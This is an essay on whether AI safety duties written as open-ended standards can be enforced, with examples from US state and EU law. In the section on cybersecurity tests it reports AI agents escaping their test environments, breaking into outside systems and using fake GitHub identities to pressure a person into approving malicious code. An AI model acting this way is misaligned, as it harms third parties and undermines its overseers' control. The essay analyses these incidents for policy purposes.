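# Can AI Safety Obligations Be Enforced When Written as Open-Ended Standards?

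## What makes a safety duty open-ended?

A safety duty is a legal obligation to keep one's activities from harming other people. Drivers, employers and landlords have long had such duties, and lawmakers have begun to place them on companies that develop artificial intelligence. Much of the new language is broad. A developer may have to take "reasonable care", manage "catastrophic risk", or follow a safety plan it wrote itself, without the law specifying what its engineers must do. Whether courts and regulators can enforce such a duty depends heavily on its form.

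### Rules and open-ended standards

California regulates drivers' speed with both a rule and an open-ended standard. A rule is a legal duty whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, such as the 65 mph maximum on most of the state's highways. A driver going 66 mph breaks that rule, and as Korobkin (2000) points out in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, no other circumstance matters under a limit of this kind. An open-ended standard is a legal duty whose content somebody works out when applying it. California's Basic Speed Law is one because it forbids anyone to drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road (LA County Public Works, *Speed Limits*). Driving at 50 mph may be lawful on a dry afternoon but unlawful in fog, and the law doesn't specify a speed limit for fog.

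According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas adjudicators decide what an open-ended standard requires afterward. Kaplow treats this as separate from how detailed a law is, so a long regulation full of exceptions can still be a rule. Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, emphasizes who makes the value judgments. Legislators make all of them when they write a rule, but an open-ended standard leaves some to the people who apply the law on the street or in the courtroom. The US Constitution has a rule that a president must be at least thirty-five, which a birth certificate can settle, and a standard that bans "excessive" bail, which requires a judgment about how much bail is too much.

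These are the ends of a scale, and duties move along it. Korobkin observes that the speed limit drifts toward an open-ended standard if courts keep excusing speeders who had good reasons. Precedent moves duties toward the rule end. Suppose a landlord must provide a "habitable" apartment, and a court decides that an apartment without heat is not habitable. Once later courts follow that decision, the duty contains a rule about heat, although leaks and insects still call for judgment. A duty that gives the judge a list of factors to weigh falls between the ends. California's "prima facie" speed limits, such as 25 mph in residential districts, also fall between them. The law considers these speeds safe under normal conditions, according to the City of Fullerton's *Vehicle Speeds*.

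Scholars disagree about what the scale from rules to standards measures and where to divide it, and *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020) concludes that the classification works best as an evocative image. That criticism of the labels is fair, but enforcement raises the narrower issue of how much of a duty's content existed before the developer acted.

Scholars also disagree about whether a word like "reasonable" has any content of its own. Legal theory has traditionally held that it has no core meaning across its many uses. Tobia et al. (2025) propose that it has one, and test the idea with a cross-cultural study of the ordinary notion. If such a core exists, a duty of reasonable care has some meaning before any court interprets it.

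### Three meanings of "standard"

Lawyers and engineers use the word "standard" for different things. An open-ended standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, is legally binding. A technical standard is a document of engineering or management practice from a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and it is voluntary unless a law makes it binding. A company can follow a NIST document completely and still fail to take reasonable care, or take reasonable care without following the document. The word "standard" in an official name doesn't show whether compliance is voluntary. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) separates binding commands from voluntary guidelines, and its examples of binding commands include the hundreds of "Federal Motor Vehicle Safety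 Standards" for automakers.

Negligence is the branch of law under which an injured person can claim compensation from someone whose carelessness caused the injury. A court measures the defendant's conduct against a standard of care, normally the caution a reasonable person would use in the same circumstances. What the standard requires therefore depends largely on the circumstances. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a casebook for law students, gives the example of a newcomer to a snowy mountain town. At some point it becomes unreasonable not to have learned to drive on ice, and the students have to consider whether someone who arrives in July gets as long to learn as someone who arrives in January.

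Korobkin places the reasonable-person test close to the pure-standard end of the scale. The standard of care is therefore an open-ended standard, which is why people confuse the two terms. But the standard of care is the test for one kind of lawsuit, negligence. *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law* (2015) stresses that the word "reasonable" appears throughout the law. A regulator may be able to enforce a duty of reasonable care even when nobody has been injured.

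### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

The AI duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as each law defines them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, found that the most popular way to decide which developers are covered was by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Schuett and colleagues caution that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and that capability is only a proxy for risk. A law can therefore use a precise number to decide who has a duty, even when it defines the duty itself imprecisely.

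Several of these companies publish a safety framework, a document describing how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A safety framework starts as a voluntary commitment and gains legal force when a law requires the company to have one and follow it.

### One duty, written four ways

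AI agents are systems that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Before releasing a model, developers and outside testers often give agents built on it hacking exercises to learn how dangerous they could be. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that some agents had gone beyond these exercises. According to DW, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

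Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. Those tests should have been offline, but a misconfiguration in the environment of a contractor, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. OpenAI (2026) added that its own model took two of those actions, and that OpenAI models had also exploited a real website from Irregular's environment.

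Suppose a legislature wants developers to prevent agents from getting into other people's computers during testing. It could write that duty in at least four ways.

| Form | How the duty might read | What settles whether there was a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended standard | A developer shall take reasonable care to keep AI agents under test from gaining access to other people's computers without permission. | Whether the precautions were reasonable in the circumstances |
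| Technical rule | A developer shall run every cybersecurity test in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and shall verify the isolation before each test. | The network settings and the record of the check |
| Outcome standard | No AI agent that a developer is testing shall gain access to another person's computer without permission. | Whether an agent gained access |
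| Management-based duty | A developer shall write a plan for keeping agents under test out of other people's computers, follow the plan, and review it every six months. | Whether the plan meets the law's requirements and the developer kept to it |

An outcome standard requires the regulated party to achieve or avoid a stated result but lets it choose the method. A management-based duty requires the party to make and follow a plan for controlling risk. The technical rule in the table draws on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which lists practices that the company now asks of outside testers. By default, the test environment can reach only the model's own programming interface, not the internet, and someone checks this before every evaluation. The company also asks testers to tell the agent in writing what is in and out of bounds, and to run a monitor that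 can end the exercise. A legislature could turn any of these practices into a rule.

The forms overlap more than the table suggests. The National Academies sort duties by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one link in the chain of causes or the whole problem. "Install a particular type of valve" is a narrow command about means, and a limit on sulfur dioxide emissions is a narrow command about ends. A duty to keep a workplace free from recognized hazards also concerns an end, but someone has to judge which hazards count as recognized, so an outcome standard can be open-ended too. A management-based duty can also be open-ended, because what counts as "good management" is quite ambiguous, as Coglianese and Lazer note in *Management-Based Regulation*.

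The four versions give very different results when applied to the summer's incidents. (This comparison assumes that the duty binds whoever runs the test, even a government body like AISI.) AISI would have broken the technical rule as soon as it switched the internet on, before any agent had done anything. Whether it would have broken the outcome standard is less clear, because the most serious attempts failed, and the standard would cover attempts only if its drafter had included them. AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The fixed reviews required by a management-based duty are meant to prevent that kind of lapse. Under a duty of reasonable care, AISI could argue that its configuration was common practice in the field, and a critic would reply that nothing was monitoring the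 agents as they ran.

The Irregular cases are quickest to decide under the outcome standard, because agents gained access to three organizations and it does not matter what anyone knew. Under a reasonable-care standard, the decision would depend on whether failing to notice an open connection was careless. Anthropic itself wrote that checking the internet paths beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, which is strong evidence, though it comes with hindsight. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to judge because the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. A developer could comply fully with an isolation rule and its agents could still escape that way.

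### Adding a safe harbor or outside guidance

A safe harbor is a provision that protects a party from some or all liability if it has done specified things. A safe harbor attached to the open-ended standard might read: "A court shall presume that a developer took reasonable care if it isolated the test environment, verified the isolation before each run and monitored the run live." A developer could still choose other precautions but would have to defend them as reasonable care. The safe harbor gives less protection if a regulator is allowed to rebut the presumption.

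Traffic law can combine a fixed rule with an open-ended standard. Under the 2007 text of the California Code, driving within the set limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves a violation of the Basic Speed Law, so a driver going 25 mph on a residential street is normally safe from a ticket but might not be on sheet ice. Decker's 2018 research paper for the UK government found that regulators rarely use either goals or rules in pure form, and often accompany goals with safe harbors and non-binding guidelines.

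A legislature can also give an outside document legal effect by naming it in a law, which is called incorporation by reference. The reference is static if it covers only one edition of the document, and dynamic if it also covers later editions. A milder version would only tell courts to consider the document when deciding what was reasonable.

In August 2026, the standards for testing agents that a law could refer to were still at an early stage. AISI had guidelines on isolating test environments, Irregular was preparing a white paper, and OpenAI was promising to bring laboratories and evaluators together to strengthen shared practices. Anthropic said it would keep refining its own list. A law that referred to a fixed version of that list would leave out later refinements, while one that referred to the latest version would let Anthropic change its competitors' legal obligations.

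### From duty to remedy

To enforce a duty, someone with authority must decide what it means, the developer must have fair notice of it, someone must prove a breach, and a court must be able to order a remedy. Enforcement can fail at any one of these four steps.

An agency, a judge or a jury may have to decide what the duty means. Under a reasonable care standard, for example, they would have to decide whether reasonable care includes live monitoring of every test. The outcome standard in the table is also unclear in places. One agent in the AISI tests invented identities on GitHub, a public site for software projects, and used them to press a real person to approve malicious code. Someone would have to decide whether that counts as gaining access to another person's computer.

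Fair notice is the constitutional requirement that a party be able to know what the law demands before the state punishes it. Critics complain that words like "reasonable" leave people unsure what the law requires of them. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, Waldron uses a "reasonable speed" law to examine this complaint, and replies that the rule of law does not require clarity at all costs. A developer that had deliberately connected its tests to the internet in the spring of 2026 would argue forcefully that it lacked fair notice, because other testers were doing the same and Anthropic's list of precautions dates only from August 31.

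The regulator must then prove a breach. Regulators can inspect and audit, or wait for complaints and incident reports, but in AI the developer and its contractors hold most of the evidence. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions; Anthropic found them by searching its own records. Under a duty of reasonable care, those records would not be enough, because the regulator would also have to show what a careful developer would have done.

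The remedy may be a fine, compensation or an order to change how the company works. Many disputes end earlier, in a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts binding obligations, usually without admitting fault. A court can order only what the law allows, and the available remedies may not fit the breach. AISI found no evidence that its agents' actions had caused real-world harm. In a case like that, if the law allowed only compensation for injury, the court would have nothing to award even if a regulator established what the duty meant, that the company had fair notice of it and that the company had breached it.

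## When is an open-ended standard better than a rule?

A rule is usually easier to enforce than an open-ended standard, but whoever writes it must first study the activity, and may choose the wrong number or procedure. Economists who write about law compare the cost of doing that work in advance with the cost of leaving it to regulators and courts. Which costs less depends above all on how often people do what the law governs.

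### Kaplow's three costs

Kaplow follows a law through three stages. Lawmakers write it, the people subject to it find out what it requires (often by paying a lawyer), and an agency or court applies it to a person's conduct. A rule takes a lot of work to write, because lawmakers have to investigate the activity and settle the content in advance. An open-ended standard takes little work to write, but others still have to do the investigation later. A company that wants to comply has to predict what a judge will find reasonable, and in a dispute the judge has to decide with expert witnesses on both sides.

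Lawmakers bear the cost of writing a law once, but the other two costs recur every time the law matters, so rules are better suited to frequent conduct. If thousands of workshops throw away the same solvent every week, one agency study can replace thousands of separate inquiries into how to dispose of it safely. Writing a rule in advance for a situation that may come up once in twenty years, or never, is probably wasted effort. The conduct also has to be similar from case to case. Car accidents are common, but many depend on facts that no other accident shares, so lawmakers can't write one answer for all of them.

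The cost of finding out what the law requires also affects how people behave. When that cost is high, some people guess instead of getting an answer they could act on. Kaplow therefore expects conduct to follow a published rule more closely than it follows the content a court later gives to an open-ended standard.

The common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct applies to simple laws, whether they are rules or open-ended standards, as Kaplow's distinction between a law's timing and its level of detail shows. A 65 mph limit treats a clear day and a foggy night alike because it is simple. Lawmakers could write separate limits for fog, darkness and worn tires, and a judge applying an open-ended standard could ignore everything except speed. A fair comparison sets a rule beside a standard of equal detail, and the main difference is then whether lawmakers decide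 what the law requires before people act or a judge decides afterward.

### A break-even example

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test their models properly before release. It can write a detailed testing rule or an open-ended standard, such as a duty of reasonable care. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one release in ten leads to a formal dispute, which costs $0.5 million to resolve under the rule and $2.5 million under the standard.

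| Cost, in millions of dollars | Rule | Open-ended standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law, once | 13 | 1 |
| Learning what it requires, per release | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Applying it, averaged over all releases | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total after 10 releases | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Total after 20 releases | 16 | 16 |
| Total after 40 releases | 19 | 31 |

The rule costs $12 million more to write than the standard and saves $0.6 million on each release, so the two break even at 20 releases (12 ÷ 0.6).

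A rule can be worth writing even though only a few companies are frontier developers, because the calculation is based on the number of releases. Five developers that each put out eight models or major updates a year would reach the twentieth release in six months.

The small number of developers does matter for learning costs. A large company with its own lawyers can work out once a year what reasonable care means and use the answer for all eight releases. If every developer does this under both the rule and the standard, the rule's advantage in learning costs shrinks from $0.40 million per release to $0.05 million. The total saving per release falls to $0.25 million, and the break-even point moves to 48 releases, or a little over 14 months.

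How long the rule lasts matters even more. With the original numbers, if models change so fast that the agency has to repeat its study every three months, each rewrite costs $13 million but covers only ten releases and saves $6 million. A rule that lasts two years covers eighty releases and saves $48 million. A requirement to disconnect hacking tests from the internet could plausibly last that long, because disconnection means much the same thing for any model. A list of the exact questions to ask a model about dangerous viruses would probably become outdated much sooner.

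Precedent can make an open-ended standard easier to apply over time, but only if someone decides cases and publishes the reasons. If there were only a handful of developers and they settled their disputes early, there would be few published decisions to consult.

The example also leaves out the harm that follows if the law requires the wrong thing, which may be larger than any of the costs it includes. A rule that allowed a disastrous release would be a bad choice even if it cost very little to apply.

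### How precise should a law be?

Well before Kaplow, Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated legal precision as a matter of degree that lawmakers choose by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. A more precise law makes outcomes easier to predict and disputes cheaper to settle, but it is harder to draft and fits unusual cases and new technology less well. Drafting is especially hard for a legislature because many members have to agree, and each added detail gives them something else to disagree about. Legislators may therefore use phrases like "reasonable care" because they could not agree on anything more specific.

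Precision itself has several parts, according to Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. A good rule is transparent, meaning that its words have clear and widely accepted meanings for the people who use it. It is accessible, meaning that they can apply it to a real situation without too much effort. And it is congruent with its purpose, so that it produces the results its author wanted. (Diver uses "rule" for any wording in which an agency states its policy, including wording as open as "unreasonable risk".)

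Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver compares three ways to write this:

- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane after turning sixty.
- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane if doing so poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident".
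- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements fall within certain combinations, set out in tables.

The age limit is completely clear, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems to match the purpose, but two medical examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they take a lot of work to use.

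Mixing the versions doesn't remove the problem. If the age limit has an exception for pilots who are "reasonably healthy", the rule is vague again. An exception for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in forty minutes is clear, but it has little to do with flying. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable, such as age, skill and alertness, also helps little unless the list gives their weights. Legislators often attach such a list to a duty of reasonable care, and Diver's point is a reason to expect little certainty from it.

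Diver also warns against judging a law by its wording alone. If everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over sixty", the phrase would be as transparent as the age limit. One could test this by asking a sample of pilots to decide hypothetical cases. Their agreement with one another would measure transparency, their agreement with the policymaker would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver considers these measures expensive and imperfect. Still, a regulator could run a similar test on frontier developers' safety staff, who are few enough to survey, before relying on a phrase like "catastrophic risk".

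The right balance between transparency and flexibility depends on the activity. Diver expects transparency to matter most for offenses that are easy to hide, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and for agencies with huge caseloads. Flexibility matters more when misclassifying a case has very serious consequences. Policymakers also tend to write vaguer criteria for licenses than for prohibitions, because a license requires a prediction about something large and complicated.

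Some features of AI safety duties favor rules, and others favor standards. A developer can easily hide a careless test because the records are on its own computers, which favors precise rules about what it must record and report. The decision to release a model is closer to a licensing decision. It requires predicting how a complicated system will behave in many people's hands, and a mistake in either direction could cause large losses, so an open-ended standard suits it better. There will also be few cases, so the cost of applying the law matters less than it does for workplace inspections, for example.

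### Too much caution or too little

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), Calfee and Craswell used a mathematical model to show that a vague duty can either let companies do as they like or frighten them into doing too little. The working paper assumes a party that knows the costs and benefits of its own conduct but can only guess how much care a court will demand. Calfee and Craswell returned to the problem in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

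Another set of invented numbers illustrates the effect. A developer can choose basic, good or extreme precautions for its tests, and if a court finds them inadequate, the developer must pay for all the harm. The last two columns give the developer's own expected cost, which is the price of the precautions plus the chance of liability multiplied by the harm. Under strong enforcement that chance is 90% with basic precautions, 50% with good ones and 10% with extreme ones. Under weak enforcement it is 40%, 30% and 20%.

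| Precautions | Price ($m) | Expected harm ($m) | Cost to society ($m) | Developer's cost, strong enforcement ($m) | Developer's cost, weak enforcement ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Good | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Extreme | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Good precautions are best for society. If a developer knew the law required exactly these, it would choose them, because they would cost it $3 million and end its liability. Under strong but uncertain enforcement, it spends another $1.5 million on extreme precautions. These prevent only $1 million more harm, but they also cut its chance of liability from 50% to 10%. Under weak enforcement, the developer chooses basic precautions and accepts the risk of liability.

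The strong-enforcement case has no bias in it, since the court is as likely to demand too much as too little. Even so, the developer doesn't end up at the right level. Calfee and Craswell put the general result in a formula. Let *x* be the amount of risk a party takes, *L*(*x*) the expected harm to others, and *F*(*x*) the chance of liability. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x\**, the party's incentive to take a little more risk is

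[1 − *F*(*x\**)] *L*′(*x\**) − *F*′(*x\**) *L*(*x\**)

where the prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with risk. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the party expects other people to bear, because a court may not find it liable. The part after it is the increased chance of having to pay for all the harm. If the whole expression is positive, the party takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the party takes too little.

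Courts can't reliably fix this by raising damages. A traditional recommendation in law and economics is to divide the damages by the chance of punishment, so that a 50% chance means double damages. In the strong-enforcement case above, doubling would make the developer's excess caution worse, because good precautions would cost it $8 million and extreme ones $5.3 million. In the weak-enforcement case, doubling happens to work, because good precautions become the cheapest choice at $6 million. But following the traditional recommendation there would more than triple the damages, and the developer would switch to extreme precautions.

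Under strong enforcement, a flat fine of $5 million would lead this developer to take basic precautions, and a fine of $8 million would lead it to take extreme ones. No flat fine would make good precautions its cheapest choice. Calfee and Craswell's formula for the best fixed fine depends on how much each added precaution lowers the chance of punishment, which a regulator enforcing a new AI law could hardly know.

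In the model, the danger of excess caution disappears if courts make a careless party pay only for the harm that careful conduct would have prevented, although the incentive to take too little care remains. The model also assumes that the party can pay. No company can pay more than it has, so liability does less to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth. For such disasters, an open-ended duty backed only by damages is more likely to produce too little caution than too much.

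### Can rules be less certain than principles?

All these models take for granted that a more detailed law is easier to predict. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, disputes that in *Rules and Principles* (2002). Braithwaite accepts that rules give more certainty when an activity is simple and stable and doesn't involve huge economic interests. When the activity is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, Braithwaite argues, principles tend to give more. (Principles here are broad open-ended standards, such as a duty to deal honestly with clients.)

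In tax law, a legislature writes a precise rule, and advisers find a transaction that falls just outside it. The legislature adds a rule to cover that transaction, and the advisers find a way around the new rule too. After some decades, each provision may be clear on its own, yet nobody can say with confidence whether a given arrangement is taxable. In Diver's terms, each rule is transparent, but the body of rules is inaccessible. A principle that taxes real economic gain is vague in borderline cases, but it applies to new schemes as soon as someone invents them.

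Braithwaite recommends using principles together with rules, and argues that certainty is greatest when the principles are binding, the rules are non-binding, and regulators and industry regularly discuss what the principles mean. The rules then serve as examples that a company can follow in ordinary cases, but it can't defend an obvious evasion by showing that it obeyed their exact words. Braithwaite's research on nursing-home inspections supports the same conclusion.

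Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, makes a similar case for Australian tax law, arguing that law drafted as principles can be more certain than detailed "black-letter" law, as well as simpler and more flexible. Pinder worked in the Treasury division that designs tax law, so this is an advocate's account. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* reports that broad provisions against tax abuse are very hard to apply, particularly in common law countries with a long history of detailed tax legislation, although they may be essential to keep the system fair. Braithwaite could answer that the detailed rules in those countries are still binding, so the broad provision has to compete with them. Even so, a legislature can't make existing detailed rules predictable just by adding a principle to them.

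Frontier AI is complex and changing, and enormous sums are at stake, so Braithwaite's conditions seem to hold. Rules can also be evaded. If a testing rule applies only above a certain amount of training computation, a developer can stop just below that threshold. But Braithwaite's claim is about whole fields of activity, and a complex field can contain simple parts. Checking a test environment's network connection before a run is a simple task, and a rule can govern it with more certainty than any principle.

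### Principles first, rules later

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, though they think some requirements could already be rules. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up regulators' capacity. They think the law should probably become more rule-based over time. It might eventually require, for example, that developers test for dangerous capabilities using a specified protocol.

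The proposal depends on this oversight. Ford, in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, concludes from the crisis that principles are risky without an effective regulator, but still prefers stronger oversight to a rush of new rules. A legislature that told AI developers to be safe but gave the regulator no staff would repeat the mistake Ford describes.

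Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions and say that a law with more rules might be preferable if those assumptions are open to dispute. Events in 2025 and 2026, mainly the incidents in which AI agents broke out of hacking exercises, are relevant to most of them.

| Assumption | Effect of events in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| A. Risks from frontier AI are changing rapidly, and people understand them poorly | Support |
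| B. Many safety practices are still at an early stage | Support |
| C. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better safety practices | Mixed |
| D. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest | Some support |
| E. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information | Support on information, mixed on expertise |
| F. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules | Weaken for some practices |
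| G. Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Little evidence |

The unknown flaw behind the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's outdated judgment about internet access both fit assumption A. Shared testing practices are still unfinished, which fits assumption B.

The evidence on C is more mixed. Anthropic drew up its list of precautions only after the Irregular incidents, and some of the other guidance comes from Irregular and AISI, which are not frontier developers. Developers clearly have most of the data, but others can also come up with good practices.

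The incidents modestly support D. Live monitoring takes a developer time and money, while a break-in during a test mostly harms somebody else, so a company has reason to monitor less than the public would want. OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing findings about their own models, which is some evidence against D, but outsiders can't tell what other companies found and kept to themselves.

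Assumption E holds that regulators lack both information and expertise. They do lack information, since without access to Anthropic's records they would have had nothing to investigate. The claim about expertise is weaker, at least in Britain, where AISI was running difficult agent tests itself, although AISI is not a regulator and its own tests went wrong too. The European Union had independent experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which suggests that officials can get some of the knowledge they lack from outside.

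Assumption F now looks too broad. A regulator could turn Anthropic's precautions into a short rule, and an inspector could check the records to see whether a developer had followed it. The law would also need a duty of reasonable care, because agents can still escape from an isolated environment. The assumption remains plausible for the question of whether a model as a whole is safe enough to release, because no comparable list of precautions exists for that decision.

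The incidents barely test assumption G. The largest developers can afford legal advice, but it doesn't remove the incentives that Calfee and Craswell described, so a well-advised company may still be too cautious or not cautious enough. The assumption also depends on who counts as a frontier developer. If cheaper computing brings smaller companies over a fixed training threshold, the law will apply to firms less able to cope with it.

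Lawmakers also need a way to decide when to replace a principle with a rule, since a field may never settle. Kaplow's reasoning suggests doing so once a regulator has asked several developers the same question about many releases and reasonable care has required the same answer each time, because most of the research for a rule is then complete. The regulator can make that answer a rule and keep the open-ended standard for questions whose answers still change.

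## Which AI safety duties are open-ended today?

Two American state legislatures have passed bills requiring AI developers to take reasonable care, but neither duty took effect. California's governor vetoed one in 2024, and Colorado repealed the other in 2026, a few weeks before it was due to start. The safety laws that remain in California, New York and Illinois instead require each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework. The European Union imposes a broad duty to assess and mitigate risk, backed by much larger fines.

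### California's vetoed duty of care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, sets out an open-ended duty for frontier AI in full legal language. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Before releasing such a model, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, and it could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of that harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

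A court would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by weighing four considerations, all "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. Diver's objection to unweighted lists applies here, but the comparison with other developers would have been of some use. Every developer would have had to publish its protocol, so a court could have seen that a company had dropped a precaution its rivals still took.

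SB 1047 also required these protocols to state their requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The Attorney General could have read the unredacted text, and an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Following the protocol would only have been evidence of reasonable care, so a developer that followed a poor protocol could still have broken the law.

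If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those maximums were $100 million and $300 million. Courts could also have awarded damages or ordered a developer to change its conduct.

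Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024). According to CIO Dive, one of his reasons was that the bill did not address smaller developers. That objection is about coverage, so it is little evidence of whether a court could have applied the duty of care.

### SB 53: a description of the developer's approach

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

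SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the minimum computing cost. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are developers that meet the threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. The topics include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow when a model crosses one, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

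The statute requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" ten topics, but it doesn't set any capability threshold or require any particular mitigation. One topic is the use of outside experts to assess risk, and a developer could arguably comply by explaining that it relies on its own staff.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more tightly than it defines the response to it. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

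- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Casualties can be counted only after a disaster, but a developer has to decide before a release whether a risk is "material", and the statute's definition sets no minimum probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a thousand deaths is presumably material and a one-in-ten-million chance may not be, but the statute leaves everything in between to judgment.

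Other parts of SB 53 are close to rules. A frontier developer must publish a report with specified contents when it deploys a new model, and it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The phrase "due care" appears in SB 53 only in the findings, where the legislature gives its reasons for acting. A court could use the findings to interpret an ambiguous clause. It could not easily use them to create a penalty for carelessness alone, because the penalty clause covers only four violations: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework.

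Late amendments made the bill milder before it passed. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The laws in New York and Illinois have the same gap, so a small company could train a very capable model, fail to report a serious incident and owe no civil penalty under any of the three laws.

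### New York adds detail, Illinois adds auditors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and signed amendments replacing its text in March 2026. The final act follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. It omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and sets lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

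New York's wording on the framework, however, is a little stricter than California's, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics. A sentence promising strong cybersecurity might count as an approach in California, but it would be hard to call it a detailed description of how the company handles cybersecurity.

New York can also make the duty more specific without new legislation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could probably publish a list of what a detailed framework must contain. A regulation prescribing the safeguards themselves would be harder to defend, because the additional requirements the act mentions concern information. Large developers pay the office's costs, which partly addresses Ford's concern about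 principles without an effective regulator. California gave no agency similar power over the contents of frameworks.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same weaker verb as California's law, "approaches". It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), it goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

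From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

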